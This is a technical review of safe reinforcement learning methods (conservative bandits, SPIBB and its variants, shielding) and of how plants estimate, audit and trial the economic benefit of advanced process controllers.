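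On a small grid problem, Daoudi and colleagues found that both COPTIMIST and the earlier model-based method kept to the constraint, but the model-based method had lower regret. On a continuous task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, COPTIMIST kept to the constraint and did almost as well as the unconstrained version. But alpha was 0.5, so the constraint allowed the learner to lose up to half of the baseline's reward. The researchers also capped the margin for error because the theoretical margin can make the algorithm too pessimistic, and with that cap the proof does not cover the experiment.

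For larger problems they replace importance sampling with neural networks that predict a policy's reward, and they estimate the uncertainty from how much several networks' predictions differ or from repeated resampling of the data. This version has no proven guarantee, but in simulated robot tasks one such learner stayed above the floor most of the time. The networks tended to overestimate rewards, so the learner had to aim for a stricter floor than the one it was meant to keep.

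### Continuous plants that never reset

Other research covers continuous states but provides a different guarantee. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives regret bounds for nonlinear systems that the learner cannot reset, but a regret bound does not cap early losses. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) enforces a minimum in every episode but assumes that the learner already has a strictly safe policy.

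*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a running budget. Its method maximises a reward, such as a data centre's energy efficiency, while limiting a separate cost, such as a penalty for poor cooling. At every step of every episode, the total cost so far must be at most (1 + lambda) times what the existing policy's cost would have been, plus a fixed allowance per step. The comparison uses the same disturbances for both policies, so the limit can apply to actual costs and not just expected ones.

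The learner never observes the states the existing policy would have reached, so it limits how far each action may depart from the one that policy would choose in the current state. The limit takes into account how long the effects could last. To calculate it, engineers have to know in advance how strongly an action can affect later states and costs. The existing policy must also keep the effects of a disturbance within known bounds. For the heat exchanger, engineers would need a limit on the damage a hot shift can do before trying one.

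*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) presents an algorithm that switches a plant between several fixed controllers. The algorithm calculates the disturbance from each observed change of state, then uses a known model of the plant to simulate what every controller would have done under the same disturbances. The comparison therefore includes the better state the plant would have been in if the incumbent had run throughout. If the incumbent is one of the candidates, the algorithm's expected extra cost relative to it grows no faster than the square root of time. This bound still allows large losses early on and is not a (1 − alpha) floor.

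The proof requires the effect of the starting state to fade exponentially under every controller, which limits the harm each switch can do. A deposit that stays until somebody cleans the exchanger fits this assumption poorly. The algorithm also keeps each controller running for a minimum time, because rapid switching can make a plant unstable even when each controller would keep it stable on its own. In one simulation the minimum was seven steps, and removing it greatly increased both the regret and the size of the plant's swings. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, estimate suitable minimum times from data when the plant's linear dynamics are unknown. They measure regret against a controller designed with full knowledge of those dynamics, not against an incumbent.

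## How can a replacement policy be certified from logged data before it runs?

Safe policy improvement computes one new policy from a log of the plant's past operation. The algorithm cannot try doubtful actions, so it must determine from the log alone where the evidence supports a change.

The log is a list of transitions, each giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If rho(policy, plant) is the value of a policy from the starting state, the requirement is

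P[ rho(new policy, plant) ≥ rho(baseline, plant) − zeta ] ≥ 1 − delta

The obvious method builds a model from the frequencies in the log, then computes the best policy for that model. For example, if 45 of 60 upward moves led to a higher temperature, the estimated probability is 75%. Laroche and colleagues call this basic RL. It does not guarantee that the new policy will do at least as well as the old one, because it tends to favour actions whose estimates are too high by chance, and chance has the most effect where the log has the fewest examples.

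### Reweighting the recorded rewards

High Confidence Policy Improvement (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) needs no model of the plant. It estimates a candidate's performance by importance sampling, the same reweighting that COPTIMIST uses, and calculates a lower confidence bound on that performance. The candidate replaces the baseline only if the bound is high enough.

The weight of a recorded run is the product, over its steps, of the candidate's probability of the recorded action divided by the baseline's. If the baseline moves a setpoint up with probability 0.2 and the candidate always moves it up, each upward step multiplies the weight by 5 and any other step makes it zero. Over ten steps, only about one run in ten million has a nonzero weight, and that weight is about ten million. The estimate is therefore almost always zero, but very occasionally it is extremely large.

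This is an extreme candidate, but Laroche and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the amount of data these methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task. The methods do keep their guarantees when the states are continuous. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) notes that the confidence bound used by Thomas and colleagues assumes a normally distributed estimate, which is false when the log contains few runs. Another version uses inequalities that don't need this assumption, but it tends to be too cautious.

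### Comparing both policies under the same model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider every model of the plant compatible with the log. For each state and action, the true transition probabilities may differ from the estimates by up to a stated error, which is larger where there is less data.

The usual test compares the new policy's return under its worst plausible model with the baseline's return under its best one. But the plant cannot follow two different models at once. Petrik and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement when both policies face the same model:

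maximise over policies the minimum over models of [ rho(policy, model) − rho(baseline, model) ]

The answer is never negative, because the baseline itself scores zero. The paper gives a small example with two plausible models.

| Policy | Return under model A | Return under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Always action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 |

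The mixed policy earns 0.5 more than the baseline whichever model is true. It fails the usual test because its worst return of 1.5 is below the baseline's best of 2. Even the baseline fails that test when compared with itself. The best safe policy here has to choose between the actions at random, because action 1 gains nothing under model B and action 2 gains nothing under model A.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In an ordinary worst-case problem, the plant moves towards the lowest-value states under the worst model, and an algorithm can find that model state by state. Here, a move to a bad state may lower the returns of both policies, and whether the gap between them widens depends on the rest of the model. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard.

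The problem becomes tractable if engineers know exactly how the plant responds to the baseline's actions, because the baseline's return is then a fixed number. The paper's practical algorithm assumes this knowledge because the log usually has plenty of data on those actions. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline sometimes takes every action, the assumption rules out error everywhere, and the method becomes basic RL.

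### How SPIBB works

SPIBB gives up the search for the largest guaranteed improvement, and in return it runs about as fast as basic RL. It works as follows:

1. It counts how often each action occurs in each state in the log.
2. It marks a state-action pair as rare if the count is below N, a threshold the user sets.
3. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the log.
4. Starting with the baseline, it calculates the value of each action in the estimated model, assuming that the current policy takes over afterwards.
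5. In every state, it gives each rare action exactly the baseline's probability. All the remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest value.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a controller can hold a setpoint, raise it, or lower it, and N is 50. The table shows step 5 for one state.

| Action | Baseline probability | Count in the log | Estimated value | Basic RL | SPIBB |
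|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.7 | 500 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Up | 0.2 | 60 | 11 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Down | 0.1 | 4 | 14 | 1 | 0.1 |

In 564 visits, this baseline should have moved the setpoint down about 56 times. Suppose the log contains only four such moves because the operators blocked most of the others.

Basic RL always chooses down because its four samples happened to average 14. SPIBB keeps the probability of down at 0.1 and shifts the 0.7 probability of hold to up, which has 60 samples. In the estimated model, the value of this state is 10.6 under the baseline and 11.3 under SPIBB's policy.

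If *down* is really worth 2, basic RL's policy is worth 2, the baseline 9.4 and SPIBB's policy 10.1. SPIBB's policy still beats the baseline by 0.7, because the two play *down* equally often and an error in its value affects them equally.

SPIBB can only improve a baseline that varies its actions. It returns an ordinary PID loop unchanged, because the log contains no well-sampled alternative.

### The guarantee and its slack

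Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB's policy meets the requirement with

zeta = [4 × Vmax / (1 − gamma)] × √[ (2/N) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / delta) ] − predicted improvement

Here gamma is the discount factor, Vmax the largest possible size of a value, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The predicted improvement is the difference between the two policies' values in the estimated model.

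The first term allows for model error by counting the gap between real and estimated value twice, once for the new policy and once for the baseline. Rare actions would normally make that gap too large for the guarantee to be useful. The proof avoids this by treating a well-sampled action and any rare baseline actions that follow it as one longer action. The log has at least N examples of each longer action, provided the baseline produced the log. In the example the operators intervened, so the proof does not apply.

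Basic RL has a similar theorem, but its N is the smallest count of any pair, which is often zero. With SPIBB, the user chooses N. Raising N reduces the error term, but more pairs then count as rare, which leaves less room to improve on the baseline. If N is high enough, SPIBB returns the baseline itself.

The paper also tests a looser variant, which may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. When the four samples of down average 14, the variant gives the same policy as SPIBB. If they average 6 instead, SPIBB still chooses down a tenth of the time, and its policy has an estimated value of 10.5. The variant always chooses up, for an estimated value of 11.

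The looser variant still provably converges, but it loses the guarantee of safe improvement because it may act on an estimate from very few samples. If the true value of down is 20, the baseline is worth 11.2, SPIBB's policy is worth 11.9, and the looser variant's policy is worth 11, which is worse than keeping the baseline.

### A hundred thousand repetitions

Laroche and colleagues first tested the methods on a five-by-five grid, where an agent has to reach the opposite corner but moves in the chosen direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers ran the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating a new log, training a policy with each method and measuring its true performance. They reported the mean and the 1% conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst 1% of runs.

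Basic RL beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large logs. The baseline took some actions so seldom that a large log might contain only one or two examples of them. The other methods had different weaknesses:

- Robust optimisation, which picks the policy with the best worst-case return, kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.
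- A method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely seen actions had a very good mean at a penalty setting of 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like basic RL, and at 0.004 it became too cautious. Even at 0.003 it had some catastrophic runs on small logs.
- Importance sampling was nearly safe but stayed well short of the best policy. Its best results came with delta at 0.9, a setting at which the certificate may fail nine times in ten.

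The looser SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The version with the guarantee did slightly worse and fell below the baseline when N was low and the log held only ten runs.

The looser variant benefited because the baseline's usual actions were better than average. When a random policy produced the logs instead, the variant with the guarantee did slightly better. With these logs, neither variant was completely safe when N was 10 or less and the log held at most 20 runs.

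The second test used randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions. With a poor baseline, basic RL did better than SPIBB on small logs, on average and in the worst runs. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal, only the SPIBB methods passed the researchers' safety test on the worst 1% of runs. A plant with a well-tuned controller is closer to the case with the strong baseline. The threshold was 10, at which zeta is far larger than any return the agent could earn. The safety in these tests is therefore an experimental result and does not follow from the theorem.

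### A softer rule and a false assumption

SPIBB uses a fixed sample threshold, treating 49 samples as too few and 50 as enough. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces this threshold with an error budget for each state. Its method, Soft-SPIBB, multiplies the change in each action's probability by the uncertainty about that action, and requires the sum over all actions to stay within the budget.

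For a problem with ten states, three actions and delta at 0.05, one of the paper's formulas gives an uncertainty of 0.17 for hold, 0.49 for up and 1.88 for down. A budget of 0.5 allows moving all of hold's probability to up, or about a third of it to down. Moving it to down looks better because down's estimated value is 14, so Soft-SPIBB would raise down's probability from 0.1 to 0.34 based on four samples.

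In experiments on random problems with a strong baseline, this extra freedom helped the faster of the two Soft-SPIBB algorithms beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Nadjahi and colleagues also presented a proof of safety, which assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. Specifically, the expected uncertainty about the next state and action must be at most kappa times the uncertainty about the current state and action, where kappa is a constant below 1/gamma.

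Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that this assumption fails in very simple cases. One example is a state whose only action leads to either of two further states with equal probability, where nothing else leads to those two states. If the log contains 100 visits to the first state, it contains about 50 to each of the others. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so it is about √2, or 1.41, times as large in each of the later states as in the first. With a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of less than 1.053.

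Two successor states are enough to break the assumption at any discount factor above about 0.707, and with more successors it fails at lower discount factors too. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems from the original experiments and, for discount factors above 0.6, found no baseline and log for which the assumption held throughout. These failures invalidate this proof of safety but not the experimental results.

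Their repair adds a second condition. In every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline according to the average returns recorded after each action. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the new policy's value is then below the baseline's by no more than

budget × Gmax / (1 − gamma)

where Gmax is the largest possible size of a return. The proof requires the recorded returns for each state and action to be independent. Returns from overlapping stretches of one long plant run are not.

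Scholl and colleagues also tried a version that counts a change in an action's probability against the budget only when the probability rises. This version has no safety proof, but it performed best of all the SPIBB methods in their tests on random problems and on a simulation of a boat near a waterfall. They tuned the settings for performance and ran all the Soft-SPIBB methods, including the repaired one, with delta at 1, which means any guarantee was only certain to hold with probability at least zero.

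### When nobody can write down the baseline

SPIBB needs the baseline's probability for every action. If operators share control with an automatic system, those probabilities may be unknown. Simão and colleagues estimate them from the log. In the example, the estimates would be 0.887 for hold, 0.106 for up and 0.007 for down. These estimates describe the controller and the operators together, which is arguably the right baseline for the comparison.

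The estimate adds a second slack term to zeta:

[2 × Rmax / (1 − gamma)] × √[ (3 × S × A + 4 × log(1/delta′)) / (2 × number of runs) ]

Rmax is the largest possible size of a reward, and the total probability of failure rises from delta to delta + 2 × delta′. The user cannot reduce this term by changing N. Otherwise, an engineer could declare that an optimal controller had produced an empty log and receive a certificate for matching that controller.

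The error term in the guarantee depends on the number of separate runs, not the number of measurements. A batch reactor produces a new run with every batch, but a continuous unit that nobody resets may have only one. With a single run, the error term is larger than the greatest possible difference between two policies, so the guarantee can't rule out any difference between the replacement and the original.

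In 250,000 experiments on small random problems, SPIBB performed slightly better on average with an estimated baseline than with the true one. But when the logs were small, its first-percentile results with the estimated baseline were close to those of the estimated baseline itself, which were worse than the true baseline's.

A harder test used a simulated helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously. This makes exact counts impossible, so the algorithms estimated them from how close recorded states were to the current one, and neural networks predicted the values. The proofs do not cover this setting. The table shows how often, over 1,000 logs of each size, a trained policy beat the true baseline's average. In the rows with an estimated baseline, the estimate came from a neural network trained to imitate the recorded actions.

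| Method | Logs of 3,000 transitions | Logs of 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Unconstrained learning | 0.1% | 7.6% |

On the smaller logs, not knowing the baseline made SPIBB only slightly better than a coin toss.

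### Small steps away from the current policy

Listing every state is impractical when the input is an image or hundreds of sensor readings. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses neural networks to compress such inputs and to learn a world model, which predicts rewards and next states. The method updates the policy repeatedly and collects new data with each version, so it does not provide an offline certificate.

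The theorem compares each new policy with the previous one. As in SPIBB, the real improvement is at least the improvement the world model predicts, minus zeta. Zeta depends on the average episode length and the model's average prediction errors. It also grows with the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of any action, which must stay below 1/gamma.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on the ratio is about 1.01. An update could therefore raise the probability of the action "up" from 0.2 to no more than 0.202, whereas SPIBB raised it to 0.9 in one step. The same change would take hundreds of updates, each with its own zeta, and the small permitted losses could add up until the plant performs well below the original incumbent. The practical algorithm also penalizes changes beyond the limit rather than forbidding them.

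Delgrange and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small maze and on 57 Atari video games with random disturbances. In the maze, it learned to distinguish two similar-looking positions and earned a reward of about 8. PPO, a widely used learning method, treated the positions as the same and earned about 4.8. Across the Atari games, the algorithm performed better overall than PPO and another method that learns a world model. However, it collected data from 128 copies of each game at once, which no plant could do with its own equipment.

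### Removing dangerous actions first

None of these certificates covers physical risk. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues combined SPIBB with a shield computed from the same log. The engineer has to specify which states are unsafe, which states are the target and which transitions are possible at all. The method then does the following:

1. It puts a confidence interval around every transition probability.
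2. For each action, it calculates the chance of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state, using the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and the safest available actions afterwards.
3. It forbids the action if the chance of failure is too high.
4. It divides the baseline's probability for forbidden actions equally among the permitted ones.
5. It runs SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

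If the shield blocks down in the example, the shielded baseline holds with probability 0.75 and moves up with probability 0.25. Both actions are well sampled, so SPIBB always moves up.

With high probability, every action the shield permits leaves a way to continue that keeps risk within a set limit. The limit applies separately in each state and does not count risk already incurred, so it does not cap the total risk over a long run. If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield permits the ones that come closest, and the guarantee does not hold in that state.

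The guarantee about reward also changes, because it now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 per shift by running close to a pressure limit, and its shielded version earns 94. A new policy that earns 96 counts as an improvement, although the plant earns 4 less than it did with the original incumbent. Management might accept that loss in exchange for lower risk, but it would have to measure the loss separately.

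Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four simulated problems: random problems with traps, the boat near a waterfall, a slippery grid with holes, and a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states. They set the permitted chance of failure at 1% in Pac-Man and 20% in the others. Shielding generally improved both the average and the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce, but made little difference when data were plentiful. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. Unsafe states carried a negative reward in all four problems, so avoiding them also raised the score. The experiments did not include a case like the pressure limit, where the safer policy earns less.

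## How do plants estimate and audit the benefit of a new controller?

Plants usually estimate the economic benefit of a new controller before the project and sometimes check it afterwards. For advanced process control, the estimate assumes that a better controller reduces variation, so the plant can run closer to a profitable limit without exceeding it more often. Engineers use historian data, the plant's time-stamped record of measurements and control moves, to calculate how much closer it can run, then convert the result to money. Unlike a safe policy improvement certificate, the estimate has no stated probability of being wrong.

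This first analysis also determines which units and controls the project includes, according to *Benefits from process control*, a 1991 study by industry and university researchers.

### The base period

Engineers first measure how the plant runs under its present controller. Muske and Finegan describe the usual procedure in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*. Engineers collect data from a period of normal operation and calculate the average and standard deviation of each variable that affects profit. If the unit runs in several modes, they do this for each mode and weight the results by the time spent in it. Setpoints should stay fixed during the period, because deliberate changes would count as poor control.

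Plant records need cleaning before they can be used to estimate a controller's benefit. In *Robust and Asymmetric Assessment of the Benefits from Improved Control*, Domański, Golonka and colleagues removed bad measurements and periods of abnormal operation from an ammonia plant's records, then subtracted slow trends.

Simple methods can give very different answers from the same records. Dolenc's *Estimating Benefits from Process Automation*, a set of slides from the automation vendor Emerson, estimates a possible saving of 0.4 pounds of steam per pound of product by comparing typical use, 1.2 pounds, with a "15% point" of 0.8. That point is about 15% of the way up the range of readings, and only 22 of the 524 readings are that low. The best 15% of readings are at or below about 0.95, which would reduce the saving to 0.25.

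Dolenc also compares average results with the best ones. In one example, a batch takes 72 minutes on average and 45 at best, so the method predicts a gain of 27 minutes per batch. Dolenc considers this conservative because it assumes no improvement beyond the present best. But the fastest batches may have been fast because of easier feed or luck, in which case the method overestimates the gain for the same reason that basic RL does.

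### Moving the average closer to the limit

The best-known rule starts from a limit that 5% of readings may exceed. Suppose a unit earns more when it runs hotter but has a maximum temperature. In a normal distribution, 5% of readings are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which engineers round to 1.65. If the same 5% applies before and after the project, then

limit = old average + 1.65 × old standard deviation

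limit = new average + 1.65 × new standard deviation

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the limit:

new average − old average = 1.65 × (old standard deviation − new standard deviation)

In Dolenc's example, the average is 342.5°F and the standard deviation is 2.8°F. If better control reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9°F, the average can rise by 1.65 times the 1.9°F reduction, or about 3.1°F, to 345.6°F.

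The calculation does not use the unit's actual limit. It implies a limit of 347.1°F, which 5% of the old readings should exceed, but fewer than 2% of the readings in Dolenc's data are above 347°F.

Engineers use a model of the process to calculate how production and energy use change at the new average, then apply prices to those changes. Suppose the plant in the running example, which runs three shifts a day, gains 1.3 units of margin per shift for each extra degree. A rise of 3.1 degrees then increases the margin by about 4 units, from 100 to 104. If a unit is worth $100, the gain is $438,000 over a year's 1,095 shifts.

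A fixed price per degree is often too simple. Wei and Craig, in *Grinding Mill Circuits*, asked mineral-processing specialists how each controlled variable affects a plant's finances, and the specialists chose curves of several different shapes for the same variable. An overfull mill may have to stop, while an underfilled one can damage its lining.

### How much will the variation fall?

The new standard deviation is a guess until the controller runs. Muske and Finegan report that engineers typically assume a 50% reduction in the variance or the standard deviation, although some have claimed reductions of up to 90% in the standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29%. Craig, Aldrich and colleagues (2011) list improvements that one major vendor reported across several industries, including a 10–20% reduction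 in quality variability. The table applies these assumptions to the example.

| Assumption | New standard deviation | Allowed rise in average | Extra margin per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation falls by 15% | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Variance halves | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Standard deviation halves | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Dolenc's example | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation falls by 90% | 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

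The largest estimate is six times the smallest, before anyone has argued about prices.

Large reductions do happen. *APC advances FCC unit performance at Pemex Deer Park refinery* (Abokor and Wicmandy, 2024) describes a controller on a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The standard deviation of one bed temperature fell from 4.7 to 1.7, according to PTQ (2024), the trade magazine that published the case. Under the 1.65 rule, the average could move by about 5 degrees. One author works for the refinery and the other for KBC, which is owned by the automation vendor Yokogawa, and companies have little reason to publish projects that failed.

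### Three rules tested on a distillation column

Muske and Finegan compare three versions of the calculation:

- **Equal operation at the limit** uses the real limit and keeps the calculated share of violations the same as before. If the standard deviation halves, the distance between the average and the limit also halves.
- **Final fractional violation** also uses the real limit, but engineers choose what share of readings may violate it after the project.
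- **Equal fractional violation** is the 1.65 rule, which replaces the real limit with one that 5% of the old readings would violate.

They tested all three on a column that separates ethanol from water. The product had to be at least 74% ethanol by weight, and the plant could recover more ethanol by running closer to that minimum. Before the upgrade, operators adjusted the main product flow ratio by hand, and purity averaged 79.82% with a standard deviation of 2.495. Afterward, the standard deviation was 0.263.

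| Method | Predicted average purity | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal operation at the limit | 74.62% | 5.20 points |
| Final fractional violation, 5% allowed | 74.43% | 5.39 points |
| Equal fractional violation, 5% | 76.15% | 3.67 points |
| Actual result | 74.54% | 5.28 points |

The 1.65 rule predicted only about 70% of the actual change. Muske and Finegan advise against the rule, arguing that if the real limit is wrong, engineers should correct it on engineering and economic grounds. They also found no justification for choosing 5%. In the temperature example, allowing only 1% of readings above the limit would raise the predicted shift from 3.1 to 4.4 degrees. A stricter standard therefore makes the project look more profitable, because the rule moves the imaginary limit further away.

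The first method's estimate was close partly by luck. The method assumes a normal distribution, which would put about 1% of the old readings below 74%, but 4.2% were actually below it. Muske and Finegan don't expect such close agreement in general.

The test was also easier than a real forecast because all three methods used the standard deviation measured after the upgrade. If an engineer had assumed beforehand that the standard deviation would halve, the second method would have predicted a purity of 76.05%, almost as far off as the 1.65 rule. The comparison covers only four hours before the upgrade and an hour and a half after it, and it measures purity, not money. One of the old controllers was also poorly tuned, so retuning it might have provided part of the benefit.

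### Heavy-tailed plant data

Plant data seldom follow a normal distribution. Domański and colleagues cite an earlier review of industrial control loops in which only about 6% had normally distributed data. Most had heavy-tailed data, in which large deviations occurred far more often than they would under a normal distribution. The researchers attribute this to complex processes, changing delays and human intervention.

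A few upsets can inflate the standard deviation and therefore the predicted benefit. Suppose a temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree 98% of the time and 10 degrees during upsets, the other 2%. The overall standard deviation is 1.73 degrees. An engineer who expects the new controller to halve it would predict a shift of 1.4 degrees. If the controller halves the ordinary variation but cannot prevent upsets, the average can move by only about 0.9 degrees before more than 5% of readings exceed the old limit.

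At the ammonia plant, Domański and colleagues predicted the improvement in five measures of efficiency, using the same assumptions but different distributions. For the measure with the largest predicted gain, the normal distribution gave 3.0%, a robust method that gives outliers less weight gave 2.5%, and the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, gave 1.5%. Across the five measures, the Cauchy estimate was 51% to 59% of the normal one.

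These are all predictions, so they cannot show which distribution best forecasts the real benefit. The researchers acknowledge that choosing a distribution can be subjective, and none of the distributions was a good fit for the measure with the 3.0% prediction.

If the average also moves 3.1 degrees closer to a limit, an upset that used to stop 2 degrees short of that limit would exceed it by about 1 degree.

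### What the surveys report

Wei and Craig sent their questionnaire to 850 professionals in 2007 and approached members of a mining institute and authors in the field. They received 68 replies. People with a strong interest in control were probably more likely to answer, so the results may not describe mills in general.

Before a project, 86% of respondents estimated the benefit from experience with similar projects, and 78% estimated the change in variation. Afterwards, 89% used experiments that switched between the old and new controllers, while 17% made a qualitative estimate. The question was about methods, so the 89% is not the share of projects that were checked. Switching by itself also guarantees little, because common mistakes in such experiments can lead to grossly incorrect conclusions (Craig and Koch, *Experiment design for the economic performance evaluation of industrial controllers*).

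Half of the respondents considered a cost-benefit analysis indispensable before a project, and they considered one afterwards less important. Fewer than half were satisfied with their analysis methods.

In a broader survey of the process industries, published in 2008, Bauer and Craig found that the main benefits were similar to those in the mills, where 71% of respondents named more stable operation, 54% higher throughput and 50% lower energy use. Labour was the largest cost in the broader survey, whereas mill respondents most often named control hardware. Bauer and Craig used their survey to develop a formal procedure for economic assessment, which Wei and Craig later applied in a simulation in *Economic performance assessment of two ROM ore milling circuit controllers*.

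*Analysis of Advanced Process Control Technology and Economic Assessment Improvement* (Asawachatroj and Banjerdpongchai, 2012) lists needs drawn from Bauer and Craig's work and related papers, including continuous monitoring of the economic benefit and the use of earlier audits to estimate the benefit of new projects. Bauer and Craig also wanted a way to calculate how the plant would perform without advanced process control under current conditions. A conservative bandit needs the same figure to set its floor when prices or feed change.

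### Checking the benefit after commissioning

Accounts from two operating companies describe weak practice in estimating and auditing the benefits of advanced process control (APC). *Advanced Process Control* (Hawkins and Hackney, 2012), from the chemical producer LyondellBasell, reports that companies often carried out projects without a formal economic analysis because people generally accepted that APC was profitable. By 2012, managers were questioning the benefits again and asking for real-time measurements. *Advanced Process Controls Across the Hydrocarbon Value Chain* (Al-Hamadah), from Saudi Aramco, reports that there are almost no universal standards for comparing the economics of APC. Both accounts come from inside the industry, and neither gives the number of projects that were audited.

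Annual results alone don't show how much a new controller saved. ChemXplore's *Rompetrol Rafinare* reports that advanced process control (APC) contributed to estimated savings of more than $2.5 million at a Romanian refinery in 2025, alongside record yields and a record low in its energy index. The refinery had been introducing APC across its units since 2020. Working out how much of the saving came from APC would require an estimate of how those units would have run under the old controls.

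Managers also follow measures other than money, such as yield, energy use and off-specification product. *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) reports that the most common reasons for maintaining an APC application are its service factor (the share of time it is switched on) and complaints or praise from operators. Its author worked for Matrikon, which sold monitoring software. Alarm counts are less prominent and do not appear among the ten types of benefit in the mill survey.

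Time in service can be a misleading measure of benefit, because a controller can be on all day and earn nothing if its limits are too tight. *Switching off*, by the APC consultant Boder, describes a refinery where the optimiser for a catalytic cracker had been off for a long time. Operators had gradually tightened the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the controllers had almost no room to move. Boder considers this the most common problem with such controllers. *Making APC Work*, by Dhaliwal, another consultant, recommends regular performance reviews for the same reason. Both articles rely on professional experience and don't count how often the problem occurs.

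Boder also explains that operators may switch APC off because the controller doesn't account for a limit they care about or because its model no longer matches the plant. Others may have missed the training or prefer to run the unit by hand. Some sites stop operators from changing most limits, so their only option is to switch the controller off, which forces engineers to deal with the underlying problem.

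### Controllers that decay

The best-known figures on decay are old. Oil & Gas Journal's 2006 article cites an average uptime of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants, taking both figures from a paper published in 2002. In the running example, if the plant earns its old margin whenever the controller is off, a gain of 4 units per shift would average 3.4 units at 86% uptime and 3.1 at 77%.

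The same article reports that APC and related optimisation systems commonly deliver only half of their original value within three years. It estimates that, without monitoring or adequate support, 25% of predictive controllers fail within months and another 40% within about three years. Control Global similarly reports that about 65% of projects are off by the second or third year if the models are not regularly maintained. Since 25% and 40% also add up to 65%, the two claims may have a common origin and should not count as independent evidence.

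Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019) cites an unnamed survey of users in which benefits fell by 30–50% within three years. Honeywell was promoting a way to prevent that loss. An article in PTQ's *ERTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025) describes APC as often underused or switched off when the process drifts, but gives no data. These sources agree, which makes it plausible that benefits decline, but most of them come from companies that sell a remedy, so the specific percentages deserve little weight.

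Even the surveys may not measure the benefit. Richmond (2010), in *Support Practices for Advanced Process Control Part 1*, asked ethylene plants how effective their APC was, but the answers came from the senior engineers responsible for maintaining it.

Decay in the APC's performance affects both the original forecast and any later comparison. If the example's gain of 4 units per shift falls steadily to 2 over three years, the plant receives 9,855 units instead of the 13,140 it expected. If the plant then tests a learning controller that earns 103 per shift against the APC, which now earns 102, the learning controller is better by 1 unit. Restoring the APC to 104 would have earned more than either.

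## How long must a plant trial run to show that a controller is no worse?

While a new controller runs the plant, nobody can measure what the incumbent would have earned in the same shift. A trial has to estimate this counterfactual from other shifts, when the feed, weather and equipment were different.

Simulation on a model of the plant can substitute for a plant trial. In *Towards an Access Economy Model for Industrial Process Control*, Rokebrand, Burchell and colleagues (2021) describe a scheme in which several controllers compete to run a plant and a selector simulates each one's moves on a model. They consider the comparison easy when the controllers only have to follow a setpoint that the selector knows. Margin is harder to compare, since a difference of 2% may well be smaller than the model's error.

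### Before and after

According to Hulbert (2002), in *Evaluation of the Economic Benefits of Milling Circuit Control*, the most popular test compares periods before and after the new controller is installed. The results are usually very misleading because something else has almost always changed as well. The linings of a grinding mill wear down, somebody recalibrates an instrument, or the ore gets harder. Engineers may also repair a fault during the installation, and management understandably refuses to reintroduce it to make the test fair.

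Suppose the feed in the running example improves, so that the margin rises by 1 unit a month under any controller. The plant runs the incumbent for two months and the new controller for the next two. The midpoints of the two periods are two months apart, so the new controller appears to be 2 units better than it is. If it earns 2 units a shift less than the incumbent, the comparison shows no difference. A longer trial reduces the noise but makes this error larger, because the midpoints move further apart.

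### Taking turns

In an on/off trial, the two controllers take turns. If they switch every shift, the same drift favours the new controller by only about 0.01 units. Hulbert recommends alternating periods of equal length, with at least four pairs and ideally many more. For ball mills, he suggests periods of one day, or a week if the trial also covers the downstream process. The analyst removes any long-term trend from the pairs, takes the difference within each pair, and applies a t-test, which compares the average difference with its uncertainty.

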